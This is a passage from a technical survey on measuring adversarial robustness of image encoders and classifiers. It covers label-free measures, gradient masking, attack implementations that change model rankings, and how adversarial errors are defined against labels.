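| MOCOv2 | 67 | 0.254 | 91.8 | −16.5 | 56.3 | 76.4 |

AMDIM has the best certified radius and the lowest overlap risk, but its breakaway risk is more than ten times SimCLR's. PixPro has the best median margin. Petrov and Kwiatkowska conclude that no standard model is the most robust, and they recommend reporting several measures together.

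The certified radius depends on labels, although it appears beside the label-free results. Petrov and Kwiatkowska computed it by applying randomized smoothing to a linear probe trained on ImageNet labels, and they averaged it only over images that the probe classified correctly. AMDIM's lead on this measure therefore reflects both the encoder and the probe.

The breakaway risks are small shares of a large collection, so they still amount to many images. Among a million images, a risk of 0.039% means that 390 are closer to the attacked image than its own original is. This is why nearest-neighbour accuracy was at most 0.1% for all seven encoders.

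### Fine-tuning MOCOv2 on attacked images

Petrov and Kwiatkowska then trained MOCOv2 for ten more epochs (passes through the training images) on a mixture of clean and attacked images. They made three versions, one each with targeted label-free PGD, untargeted label-free PGD, and an attack on the contrastive loss of a whole batch of images. The table again gives percentages.

| Measure | Original MOCOv2 | Targeted | Untargeted | Contrastive loss |
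|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 67 | 60 | 60 | 57 |
| Universal quantile, ε = 0.05, 50 steps | 99.9 | 75.4 | 30.4 | 3.4 |
| Breakaway risk | 0.254 | 0.049 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0.0 | 17.0 | 35.6 | 64.4 |
| Overlap risk | 91.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Median margin | −16.5 | 61.5 | 67.5 | 76.0 |
| Impersonation, 3 steps | 34.2 | 18.9 | 15.7 | 15.2 |
| Impersonation, 10 steps | 62.8 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 54.6 |
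| Impersonation, 50 steps | 76.4 | 76.2 | 71.8 | 71.9 |

The new versions improved greatly on every label-free measure, and they also did better under center smoothing, which masked gradients cannot affect. The linear probes improved too. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.935, certified accuracy was three times that of the original, though this is almost the largest radius the procedure could certify at the noise level used.

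Protection against impersonation was much weaker. Training on the contrastive loss cut the success rate of three-step attacks from 34.2% to 15.2%, but that of 50-step attacks only from 76.4% to 71.9%. This was far less protection than an overlap risk of zero had suggested. Petrov and Kwiatkowska say that the successful images now contained visible distortions that a human reviewer could notice, some resembling features of the target animal. They also expect longer training to help.

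### Short attacks and the choice of distance

Removing the labels doesn't remove the dependence on the attack. These are the universal quantiles for untargeted attacks at ε = 0.05, where lower is better:

| Encoder | 5 steps | 10 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixPro | 14.4% | 85.6% | 99.9% |
| SimCLR | 43.7% | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| MOCO variant | 46.8% | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| MOCOv2 | 65.1% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
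| SimSiam | 72.6% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| AMDIM | 81.3% | 98.5% | 99.9% |

Petrov and Kwiatkowska cite the gap between PixPro and AMDIM at five steps as evidence that the measures can distinguish encoders. That gap disappears after 50 steps, and SimCLR falls from second best after five steps to worst after ten. The early differences therefore show how quickly the attack works on each encoder, and the budget is large enough for almost any of them to fail completely.

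The step size explains much of this. Each step changes a colour value by at most 0.001, so five steps can move it only 0.005 from its random start, a tenth of the 0.05 budget. Doubling the budget to 0.10 even improved some scores. For example, PixPro's quantile after ten steps fell from 85.6% to 77.5%. An exact measure could not improve with a larger budget, because every alteration allowed at 0.05 is also allowed at 0.10.

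The overlap risks were measured with attacks of only ten steps, and longer attacks would probably have made them much higher. If both attacks on a pair leave less than half of the original distance, the two representations must have passed each other. After 50 steps at the same budget, the median targeted attack left 44% of the original distance for AMDIM and less for the other six encoders. With 50 steps, AMDIM's overlap risk would therefore probably be above 50%, rather than the 34.3% measured with ten.

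Rankings also depend on how the evaluator measures distance between representations. The figures above use ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, SimCLR drops from second to fifth of the six encoders after five untargeted steps, and SimSiam rises from fifth to second. Which differences between representations matter would be clear given a task, but these measures are designed to work without one.

### Sensitivity that no task uses

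Suppose an encoder has two features and represents a cat as (1, 0) and two dogs as (−1, 3) and (−1, −3). A classifier can separate them by the sign of the first feature. If an attack changes only the second feature and moves the cat to (1, 2.5), the classifier still labels it a cat. But the cat is now 2.5 from its original position and only 2.06 from the first dog, so it counts towards breakaway risk.

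A small shift can do more damage than a larger one. If another cat at (0.1, 0) moves by only 0.2, to (−0.1, 0), the classifier labels it a dog. The label-free measures would barely reflect that shift.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska acknowledge that their requirement is stricter than robust classification, since it covers an intermediate stage of the model as well as its output. The stricter requirement has some appeal for a public encoder, because a feature that is irrelevant to one task may be essential to another. But a developer choosing an encoder for a known task could reject a suitable one because of features that don't matter for that task.

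The first table offers some evidence that many attacks do push representations in unusual directions. The untargeted attacks moved most images farther than almost any two ordinary images are apart, yet breakaway risk stayed below 0.5%. The attacked representations must therefore have been even farther from nearly all other images than from their originals. They had left the region where ordinary images lie, and classifiers can differ in how they treat such points.

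### RVCL: a certified radius without labels

Wang and Liu's framework for encoders trained by contrastive learning, RVCL, uses neither labels nor an attack. Given an image x and a different image t, it looks for the largest ℓ∞ budget within which every altered version x′ of x stays more similar to x than to t. RVCL makes the same comparison as breakaway risk but uses a proof instead of a search.

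They measure similarity by the angle between representations, so x′ is still closer to x whenever

$$\left(\frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|_2}-\frac{f(t)}{\|f(t)\|_2}\right)\cdot f(x')>0$$

The bracket is fixed once x and t are known, so the left-hand side is a weighted sum of the encoder's outputs. This sum is like one more linear layer of the network, so existing verification software for classifiers can bound it. A binary search finds the largest budget that the software can certify. Averaging this budget over several other images t and then over the test images gives the encoder's score.

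Wang and Liu also offer a theorem that the encoder's exact radius is never smaller than that of a linear probe trained on its output. This doesn't support their conclusion that a larger encoder radius implies better robustness on the task, because the probe's radius need not increase when its upper bound does. The bound was also very loose in their CIFAR-10 tests, where the average certified radius was about ten times as large for the encoder as for the probe.

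The theorem's proof relies on the assumption that a probe's confidence depends only on how similar the altered representation is to the original, which can be false. In the example with one cat and two dogs, the attack brings the cat closer to a dog in both angle and distance, but no change to the second feature can fool the probe, so the probe's radius is larger than the encoder's.

RVCL's certificates are still valid for the encoder. Their main practical limit is network size. Wang and Liu tested networks of at most five layers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and computed the average radii on 100 images. On CIFAR-10, a tighter verifier took 922 seconds on average, compared with 3.7 seconds for the quick one, and found almost the same radii within the time limit.

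### Target similarity in six contrastive encoders

Encoders such as OpenAI's CLIP place images and text in the same feature space. An attacker can therefore alter an image so that its features resemble those of the text "dog", then report the new similarity as proof of success. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (Yang and Zhou, October 2026) tested whether this similarity, computed inside the attacked encoder, also holds in a separate model.

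They attacked CLIP, a similar encoder called SigLIP, and four versions of CLIP with adversarial training. The separate judge was a supervised ResNet-50 that had no part in the attack. From its scores z for the 1,000 ImageNet labels, they computed a margin for the target label a:

$$m_a=z_a-\log\Big(\operatorname{mean}_{c\ne a}e^{z_c}\Big)$$

The evidence for the target is the rise in this margin after the attack, minus the average rise for 16 other labels chosen at random. The subtraction removes changes that would favour any label. For scale, an equal blend of an image and a real picture of the target produced evidence of about 5.4, or 4.7 in a repeat of the test on other images.

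These are their results at an ℓ∞ budget of 64/255, which is very large, for 300 attacks on each encoder:

| Encoder | Similarity to target text | Evidence in the judge | Target among judge's top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.49 | 0.66 | 2.0% |
| FARE (robust CLIP) | 0.38 | 3.29 | 18.0% |
| TeCoA (robust CLIP) | 0.32 | 4.98 | 26.7% |
| PMG (robust CLIP) | 0.32 | 4.90 | 26.3% |
| TRADES (robust CLIP) | 0.32 | 4.30 | 21.3% |
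| SigLIP | 0.28 | 0.35 | 1.3% |

Across the six encoders, the rank correlation between the first two columns is 0.03. Plain CLIP reached the highest similarity, but the judge found almost no trace of the target in its images. Within each robust encoder, images that gained more similarity tended to gain more evidence of the target, with correlations from 0.24 to 0.51 over three budgets, while within plain CLIP the correlation was about zero. In a separate set of images, a stronger attack on CLIP raised its similarity from 0.49 to 0.63, while the evidence fell from 0.75 to 0.61.

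Similarity in an encoder's own space is therefore a poor basis for comparing encoders, even where it is useful within one. But Yang and Zhou didn't test any models built on the six encoders, so their study doesn't show that plain CLIP is safe. A classifier built on CLIP would receive the altered representation and might well fail, even though a ResNet-50 does not.

### Whether label-free scores predict robustness on tasks

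No one has yet shown that a label-free measure can predict which of several encoders will be most robust to attacks on a task. *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* (Nguyen, Lim and Torr, 2022) warned that an encoder robust to attacks on its contrastive loss might not be robust to attacks on a task's loss. *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2021) noted that earlier work had achieved robustness on tasks largely by adversarially training the final model.

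Petrov and Kwiatkowska used linear probes to check their measures, mainly by comparing MOCOv2 with fine-tuned versions of it. Their results for the seven standard encoders allow a harder test. The relative quantile should predict impersonation well, because both involve moving one image's representation towards another's. After 50 steps, with ε = 0.10 for the quantile, the rank correlation between a better quantile and greater resistance to impersonation is −0.71. AMDIM has the best quantile and the highest impersonation rate, and MOCOv2 has the worst quantile and the lowest rate. For short attacks of five and three steps, the correlation is 0.46.

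A reversal is plausible for long attacks, although the comparison covers only seven encoders and the two tests used different images. Long attacks on AMDIM ended with 47% of the distance to the target remaining, and moving more than halfway may be enough to cross a classifier's boundary. Once an attack has crossed it, moving closer to the target improves the attack's score without changing the classifier's prediction.

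Fine-tuning a newer encoder, MOCOv3, reduced overlap risk from 62.8% to between 4.4% and 9.6% in the three fine-tuned versions, but impersonation increased. It rose from 90.2% to more than 95% after 50 steps, and from 21.0% to between 22.7% and 38.3% after three steps. Anyone who selected a version by overlap risk would have chosen an encoder that was easier to exploit. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest that the fine-tuning may have been too gentle, and they leave better predictors of task robustness to future work.

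The evidence for RVCL is more favourable but narrow. As Wang and Liu trained an encoder against larger perturbations, its certified radius and the robust accuracy of a linear probe trained on clean images both rose. They used one network design for each dataset and varied only the strength of adversarial training. Almost any sensible measure would rise in that experiment, so the result is weak evidence of how well RVCL compares encoders with different designs or training methods.

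*SynBench* (Ko, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2022) replaces real images with synthetic data. The inputs come from two overlapping Gaussian distributions, for which theory gives the best possible trade-off between accuracy and distance to the decision boundary. The method passes these inputs through an encoder, computes the trade-off again from the representations, and scores the encoder by the ratio of the areas under the two curves. The paper reports that the score matches the performance of linear probes on several vision transformers, a common type of image network. However, its leading example concerns accuracy on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images, and corruptions such as noise or blur are not chosen by an attacker. The score also uses distances between representations, so it doesn't measure how far a worst-case change to the input could move them.

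The clearest evidence of prediction comes from Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*. They edit an image in various ways, such as compressing or blurring it, and encode every version. Their score, DivergenceRadius, is the radius of the smallest ball that holds all the representations:

$$R(x)=\min_{c}\max_{k}\|f(P(x,k))-c\|_2$$

P(x, k) is the image after an edit of strength k, and c is the centre of the ball. The score needs no labels. On ImageNet and on a set of food pictures, accuracy on the edited images fell roughly linearly as the radius grew. A line fitted to half of the images predicted accuracy on the other half with little error.

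Fitting that line requires task labels, and Liu and colleagues fitted it separately for each classifier. It predicts which images will be difficult for a given model, but not which of two models will do better. Comparing encoders by the radius alone gives mixed results. DINO v2, an encoder from Meta, had a smaller average radius than a CLIP model of the same size under JPEG compression (0.038 against 0.084) but a larger one under defocus blur (0.146 against 0.108). These are all ordinary edits, and Liu and colleagues leave adversarial changes to future work.

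## Does the choice of attack change which model wins?

A weak attack can only make a model look more robust than it is, because it misses harmful alterations that exist. This doesn't have to spoil a comparison. If the attack misses them on 10% of the images for both of two models, both scores are ten points too high and the better model still wins. With b₁ and b₂ as the shares of images on which attack A misses them, the measured lead of model 1 is

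$$\mathrm{RA}_A^{(1)}-\mathrm{RA}_A^{(2)}=\big(\mathrm{RA}^{(1)}-\mathrm{RA}^{(2)}\big)+(b_1-b_2)$$

The attack can change the order of the models only if b₁ and b₂ differ. Suppose the true robust accuracies are 50% and 45%. An attack that misses adversarial examples for 10% of the test inputs on each model gives 60% and 55%. An attack that misses them for 2% on the first model and 9% on the second gives 52% and 54%, so the less robust model wins, even though this attack is stronger than the first one on both models.

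Yu and colleagues report a case where a weak attack greatly inflated a model's robust accuracy but did not change which model won. They compared an undefended ImageNet network with an adversarially trained one at 16/255. Under 30 steps of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, the networks kept 7.3% and 45.7% accuracy. Under 30 steps with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which compares the correct label's score with the highest wrong label's score, they kept 4.6% and 12.5%. The adversarially trained network stayed ahead, but its lead shrank from 38.4 points to 7.9. Running PGD for more steps would not have exposed the inflation, since that network's developers had reported 42.6% accuracy after 2,000 steps.

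### Gradient masking and saturated outputs

Gradient masking is the main reason an attack misses far more adversarial examples on one model than on another. Defensive distillation, a defence from 2016, causes it by saturating the network's outputs. During training, the developers divide the network's scores by a constant called the temperature, say 100, before softmax turns them into probabilities. To make confident predictions despite the division, the network has to learn scores about 100 times larger. After training, the developers remove the division, but the scores stay large.

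When a model's scores are very large, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, so PGD stays at its random starting point even if the boundary between the labels is close. Croce and Hein designed the DLR loss to avoid this problem. Carlini and Wagner's loss uses the scores themselves, so its gradient does not vanish when the probabilities round to 0 or 1.

Gradient inhibition is another defence that depends on vanishing gradients. Yu and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks in four ways and measured their accuracy under attack at 8/255.

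| Training | FGSM | PGD, 30 steps | Carlini and Wagner's loss, 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Defensive distillation | 72.6% | 72.3% | 0.0% |
| Gradient inhibition | 79.8% | 79.7% | 0.1% |
| Adversarial training | 55.7% | 39.6% | 38.7% |

Adversarial training comes third under PGD, 40 points behind gradient inhibition, but it is the only one of the four with meaningful robustness under the other loss. PGD's error was under one point for the adversarially trained network and at least 72 points for the distilled one, so b₁ − b₂ was far larger than any real difference. The ranking also reverses on MNIST, where distillation leads adversarial training by 97.1% to 92.3% under PGD but scores 0.0% under the other loss, compared with 90.3% for adversarial training.

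Saturation is only one way to mask gradients. Jumps in the network's output and added randomness can do it too.

### Defences that adaptive attacks broke

Defensive distillation cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, according to its developers. Carlini and Wagner then designed attacks that succeeded every time against both distilled and undistilled networks.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. Seven relied on some form of gradient masking, and the other two used adversarial training. Adaptive attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, under the threat models that the defences' developers had chosen.

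By 2020 most developers knew they should test their defences with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen published defences whose developers had attempted this, and got around all of them. They chose the defences for teaching purposes, so the result doesn't estimate how often published defences fail. It does show that a failed adaptive attack is weak evidence of robustness when the people who ran it would prefer it to fail.

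One of the thirteen was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, making the network's output jump. Its developers reported a robust accuracy of 52.4%, which would have put it ahead of the PGD-trained model from Mądry and his co-authors. Later attacks cut that figure to 7.40%.

A more recent dispute concerns diffusion-based purification. The defender adds random noise to each incoming image, cleans it with a diffusion model (an image generator trained to remove noise), and classifies the result. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) traces much of this defense's apparent robustness to two faults in the evaluations. Earlier attacks had used incorrect gradients, because differentiating through the many cleaning steps is difficult. Evaluators had also tested each altered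 image on a single random cleaning, although an attacker can usually submit the same image again. If an altered image fools the classifier in 20% of cleanings, a single test will usually count it as a failed attack, but the probability that at least one of ten submissions succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. When Kassis and colleagues corrected both faults, the robustness collapsed. Classifying by majority vote over several cleanings restored part of it, but they then designed another attack that defeated the vote too.

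RobustBench excludes randomised defences, so it would not have listed such a defence. This exclusion protects the leaderboard, but it means purification is judged on whatever attacks its developers and critics write.

### AttackBench and the software behind an attack

Naming the attack does not fully specify the test, because evaluators usually run someone else's code. Cinà and colleagues collected 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks from six public libraries and the attacks' original developers. With default settings, they ran these on five CIFAR-10 models using the full test set, and ran fewer of them on four ImageNet models using 5,000 images.

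AttackBench limits each implementation to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. A wrapper around the model counts the passes and, once they run out, returns the correct label and a zero gradient, so the attack can't make further progress. The wrapper also keeps the smallest successful alteration found at any point. Many libraries return only the last alteration they tried, so someone using them directly may get worse results than AttackBench reports.

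AttackBench runs each fixed-budget attack at ten perturbation budgets to find the smallest alteration for each image, and all ten runs share the 2,000 passes. It scores each implementation with the optimality index (the share of the pool's damage that one attack does alone) and averages the scores over the models. No implementation reached 100%.

The same attack could end up near the top or near the bottom of the ranking:

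| Attack and setting | Higher score | Lower score | Known difference in the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 90.9% (original) | 26% (ART library) | ART makes five random starts instead of one |
| APGD, ImageNet, ℓ2 | 95.9% (AdvLib library) | 36.2% (original) | AdvLib uses the DLR loss, the original cross-entropy |
| APGD, ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 97.0% (AdvLib library) | 39.1% (original) | the same |

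The limit on passes partly explains the ART result. With five starts, each run takes about five times as many passes, so the search runs out before it reaches the smaller budgets. With unlimited passes, the extra starts should help. The limit is still realistic for an evaluator with a fixed amount of computing time.

The change of loss may not fully explain the other two rows. On CIFAR-10, the original code and AdvLib's version scored about the same under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, even though they use different losses.

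Cinà and colleagues announce five programming errors and describe three of them:

- The original code of the Brendel–Bethge attack crashes unless every image in the batch is misclassified at the start.
- DeepFool in the TorchAttacks library crashes if an image's label number equals the number of classes.
- The ℓ0 version of FMN in the Foolbox library crashes when it projects the image back into the allowed region.

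An evaluator will notice a crash, so the more dangerous differences in the table are those that let the program finish normally and print a high robust accuracy. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, add that libraries often rewrite attacks without checking them against the original code, and they advise evaluators to inspect an implementation before relying on it.

If everyone used the same poor implementation, the order of the models might survive. But a poor attack is not equally poor on every model. The extended version of AttackBench gives optimality scores for each CIFAR-10 model separately. These are the scores of three ℓ0 attacks, which try to change as few pixels as possible:

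| Model | σ-zero | PGD-ℓ0 | VFGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 97.2% | 51.0% | 66.9% |
| Certified defence | 99.3% | 86.9% | 94.3% |
| Adversarial training meant to generalise to unseen attacks | 99.2% | 42.6% | 74.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | 96.7% | 91.0% | 87.5% |
| Adversarial training with data augmentation | 99.8% | 61.8% | 78.2% |

The optimality of the strongest attack, σ-zero, varies by about three percentage points from model to model, while that of PGD-ℓ0 varies by 48. A difference of 48 points can easily reverse a ranking. For example, suppose two models' curves would each enclose an area of 10 if no attack succeeded. The whole pool of attacks reduces this area to 4 for model P and 3 for model Q, so P is more robust as far as anyone knows. An attack with an optimality of 91% on P and 42.6% on Q would leave areas of 10 − 0.91 × 6 = 4.5 and 10 − 0.426 × 7 = 7.0, so Q would appear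 much more robust.

Cinà and colleagues rank attacks, not models, so it is unknown whether PGD-ℓ0 would reverse the order of any real pair among the five models. The scores for k-winners-take-all may also be too high, because the pool contains only gradient-based attacks.

### Two tests of 326 ImageNet models

*Beyond Accuracy* has the largest comparison of two protocols, covering 326 ImageNet models that mostly had no adversarial training. Its own protocol runs FGSM and ten-step PGD at 8/255, divides the accuracy under each attack by clean accuracy, and takes the geometric mean of the two results. A model that keeps 40% of its clean accuracy under FGSM and 10% under PGD gets √(0.4 × 0.1) = 0.2, twice its PGD result. Scoring each image by the worse of its two outcomes would have given at most 0.1.

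The averages for groups of models show why the mean score fell from 0.20 to 0.04 under AutoAttack, and why the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. A1 is a long training recipe (600 passes through the data) without adversarial training. Each group is below a group of comparable models with ordinary training.

| Group | Models | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 11 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
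| Adversarial training | 11 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Ordinary training | 19 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| A1 recipe | 19 | 0.47 | 0.05 |

The A1 models look almost as robust as the adversarially trained ones under FGSM and PGD, but they have almost no robust accuracy under AutoAttack. An A1 version of SENet-154 scored 0.69 under FGSM and PGD, while an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 0.36. That ranking is almost certainly wrong, because nearly all models without adversarial training scored below 0.1 under AutoAttack. The pattern looks like gradient masking, though *Beyond Accuracy* does not investigate the cause.

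The rise from 0.52 to 0.68 is odd, because a stronger attack at the same budget can't raise a score. AutoAttack probably had a smaller budget, most likely the 4/255 that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. In that case, the correlation of 0.64 reflects changes in both attack and budget, so it doesn't show how much the attack alone reordered the models. The smaller budget makes the A1 result more striking, since those models collapsed under changes that were probably only half as large.

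The collapse also means that the correlation mostly reflects how the collapsed models rank against each other, which hardly matters to anyone choosing a robust model. Under AutoAttack the standard deviation of the scores was only 0.03, so most of the models sit in a narrow band just above zero. If the eleven adversarially trained models in the table were the only ones above that band, 93% of all possible pairs would consist of two collapsed models. A coefficient of 0.64 is therefore consistent with either perfect agreement or serious disagreement about the robust models.

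The choice of attack can also give robustness too much weight when it is averaged with other qualities. *Beyond Accuracy* combines nine measures, from calibration to the number of parameters, by counting how many standard deviations each model lies from the mean on each measure. With AutoAttack, a robustness of 0.7 is (0.7 − 0.04)/0.03 = 22 standard deviations above the mean. On the first protocol, the same score would be 4.5 standard deviations above it. Robustness therefore outweighs the other eight measures, and all five models at the top of the combined ranking are adversarially trained.

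*Beyond Accuracy* concludes from this that AutoAttack is too strong for its purposes, and notes that nearly all of its comparisons between groups of models come out the same way under both protocols. That agreement supports its broad conclusions, but it doesn't justify using the weaker protocol to choose a model. FGSM and PGD produce a wide spread of scores, but much of that spread reflects how well a model resists those two attacks in particular. For example, models that first learned without labels and were then fine-tuned scored 0.24 under FGSM and PGD, compared with 0.16 for ordinary models, but both groups scored 0.07 under AutoAttack.

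### Whether strong attacks agree about adversarially trained models

Defenders of robust accuracy can reply that these reversals involve models nobody should have trusted. Weak attacks fail on saturated, random or undefended networks, but adversarial training usually leaves gradients that an attack can follow. These defenders argue that any competent attack will rank adversarially trained models in nearly the same order.

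Yu and colleagues' figures for three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks mostly support this:

| Network | PGD | Carlini and Wagner's loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 44.3% | 43.1% | 1.2 points |
| ConvNet | 39.6% | 38.7% | 0.9 points |
| DenseNet | 39.1% | 38.8% | 0.3 points |

ResNet-18 won by more than four points under either loss. ConvNet and DenseNet swapped places because PGD overstates ConvNet's accuracy by 0.6 points more than DenseNet's, enough to reverse a 0.5-point lead. Three more networks used the same designs but were trained with gradient regularisation, which penalises steep gradients. Those networks lost between 1.2 and 1.4 points and kept their order. Across all six networks, one of the fifteen pairs changed places.

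So the reply holds for clear leads but not for near ties, such as the 0.12-point gap between the top two ImageNet models on RobustBench's 2025 list.

Adversarial training also doesn't guarantee that an attack can follow a model's gradients. Bilateral adversarial training ranks well above ordinary PGD training under APGD with the cross-entropy loss, but well below it under all of AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues' ImageNet network, whose robust accuracy fell 33 points when the attack's loss function changed, was also adversarially trained. They attribute the drop to vanishing gradients, but the attacks may also have had different goals. This could matter because, with 1,000 labels, an attack that must reach one particular label succeeds much less often than one that accepts any error.

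Strong attacks can also disagree under ℓ2. On one ImageNet model, AutoAttack and the ensemble that Scionis and her co-authors built differed by almost five points.

### What would settle a comparison between two models

Suppose model 1 keeps 60% accuracy under attack and model 2 keeps 57%, on the same 10,000 images. Model 1 then classifies 300 more images correctly than model 2. To reverse the order, a better attack would have to reduce model 1's count by over 300 more images than it reduces model 2's.

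Only a certified accuracy above 57% for model 1 can prove that it is more robust than model 2. Each additional image that attacks break on model 2 lowers this threshold. Attacks on model 1 can weaken the evidence that it is more robust, but they can't prove that it is.

Large networks rarely have useful robustness certificates, so comparing two models usually requires attacks designed for each one. At least one of these attacks should work without gradients. We can then be confident in a model's lead if it is much larger than the further drop in accuracy that such attacks have caused in similar models. MeanSparse failed this test on RobustBench because adaptive attacks lowered its accuracy by more than the method had appeared to raise it.

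A fair comparison requires attacking both models with equal effort. The top CIFAR-10 network scored 0.61 points higher than its MeanSparse version, but only the MeanSparse version was tested with an attack written specially for it. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the original is more robust, since an attack tailored to the original with the same effort might lower its score too.

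## Does the choice of labels change which model wins?

Once an attack has produced an altered image, the evaluator still needs a rule for deciding whether the model's answer to it is wrong. Leaderboards compare the answer with the label that the original image has in the dataset. They assume that this label is correct, that no other label would also be acceptable, and that the alteration hasn't changed it. Each assumption can fail. (With language models, a judge takes the label's place.)

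### Three definitions of an adversarial error

*Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) points out that researchers have used three definitions of an adversarial error. Here f is the model, c is the true label, x is the original image, and x′ is an altered version within the budget.

| The model's answer to x′ differs from | Condition | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|
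| the original image's label | f(x′) ≠ c(x) | corrupted instance |
| the model's own answer to the original | f(x′) ≠ f(x) | prediction change |
| the altered image's true label | f(x′) ≠ c(x′) | error region |

Ordinary robust accuracy compares the model's prediction with the original label, c(x). If no allowed alteration changes the true label, then c(x′) = c(x), so comparing with the original label gives the same result as comparing with the true one. If the model also classifies the original input correctly, then f(x) = c(x) and all three definitions give the same result.

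When an attack can change the true label, a flawed model can look more robust than a perfect one. Diochnos and colleagues show this with random bit strings, which the attacker changes by flipping bits. A string is positive only if four particular bits are all 1. One classifier uses exactly this rule. Another also requires 16 other bits to be 1, so it misclassifies about 6% of strings. The table gives the average number of flips needed to cause an error.

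| Classifier | Original label | Own answer | True label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rule, 4 bits | 2.1 | 2.1 | no error possible |
| Strict rule, 20 bits | 9.5 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

About half of the 20 bits start as 0, and the attacker has to flip all of them to make the strict rule answer "positive". This makes the rule's answer hard to change, which is a fault when the true label has changed. Diochnos and colleagues therefore recommend comparing the model's answer with the true label. Their example is extreme because a single flip can change the true label, whereas researchers choose perturbation budgets for images that are meant to leave it unchanged.

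### Robust accuracy and the share of correct answers kept

The model's clean errors also matter. Suppose model X has higher clean and robust accuracy than model Y:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 80% |
| Robust accuracy | 50% | 48% |
| Share of correct answers kept | 52.6% | 60% |
| Share of all answers that never change | 50–55% | 48–68% |

X wins on robust accuracy, which a user can use to estimate how many of all incoming images the model will classify correctly under attack. Y wins on the share kept, which is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy. A researcher can use it to see how often an answer that was correct before the attack stays correct. The last row is a range because it also counts wrong answers that stay the same under attack, and the other figures don't show how many of those there are. Measures of an encoder's representations also compare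 the model's output under attack with its output before the attack, so they need no labels.

In general, the two rankings disagree when X leads on robust accuracy but its lead on clean accuracy is proportionally larger:

$$1<\frac{\mathrm{RA}_X}{\mathrm{RA}_Y}<\frac{\mathrm{CA}_X}{\mathrm{CA}_Y}$$

Here CA is clean accuracy. In the example the ratios are 1.04 and 1.19.

The share of correct answers that a model keeps under attack is a poor way to choose a model. A classifier that answers "cat" to every CIFAR-10 image is right 10% of the time and keeps 100% of its correct answers. The measure also compares models on different images. If Y classifies 80% of the images correctly, and X classifies those and another 15% correctly, the extra images are probably difficult and easy to attack. If the attack succeeds on all of them and X is still right on 50% of the full test set, X keeps 50 of its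 95 points, or 53%, which is less than Y's 60%. But on the images that both models classify correctly, X keeps 50 of 80 points, or 62.5%, which is more than Y.

Restricting the test to images that every model classifies correctly avoids this problem. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, attacked 18 ImageNet networks on 1,000 images, leaving out each network's own clean errors. They repeated the experiment on the 327 images that all 18 networks had classified correctly and reported consistent results. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Categorical Label Representations for Image Classification*, scored their networks both on all images and on those each network had classified correctly before the attack, and the ranking stayed the same. However, Chen, Li and colleagues used only FGSM and a five-step attack, and neither study compared adversarially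 trained networks, whose clean accuracies can differ widely.

### When an allowed alteration changes the true label

A norm measures the size of a change to an image, not whether the change alters the correct label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 size of 19. Random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A classifier should change its label for the pineapple but not for the noise, so it would be wrong to require the same label for every change of that size. They also prove that constructing a distance that always matches the true labels is as hard as the classification task itself.

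An invariance-based adversarial example is an image altered so that its true label changes but the model's answer does not. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen et al., 2018) showed that one can change what almost any MNIST or ImageNet image depicts without changing a network's hidden activations. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reported that networks trained to resist small ℓp changes were more vulnerable to these examples than undefended networks.

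Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST with an attack that doesn't use the model at all:

1. Take a test digit and search the training set for digits with a different label.
2. Rotate, shift, shear and resize those digits slightly, and pick a version close to the test digit.
3. Under ℓ∞, move each pixel towards that version as far as the budget allows. Under ℓ0, copy over only the groups of pixels that matter.
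4. Ask people what digit they now see.

Forty people labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The ℓ0 attack succeeded on 55 of 100 digits, changing 26 pixels on average. The ℓ∞ attack succeeded on 21 digits at a budget of 0.3 and on 37 at 0.4. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand within the 0.4 budget, and 88% of those alterations succeeded.

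The table compares each model's ordinary robust accuracy with how often its predictions matched people's labels on the digits whose label had changed. ABS and Binary-ABS are two versions of a published MNIST defence, and the sparse defence is designed for ℓ0 attacks.

| Model | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Agreement with people, ℓ∞ 0.3 | Robust accuracy, ℓ0 25 pixels | Agreement with people, ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
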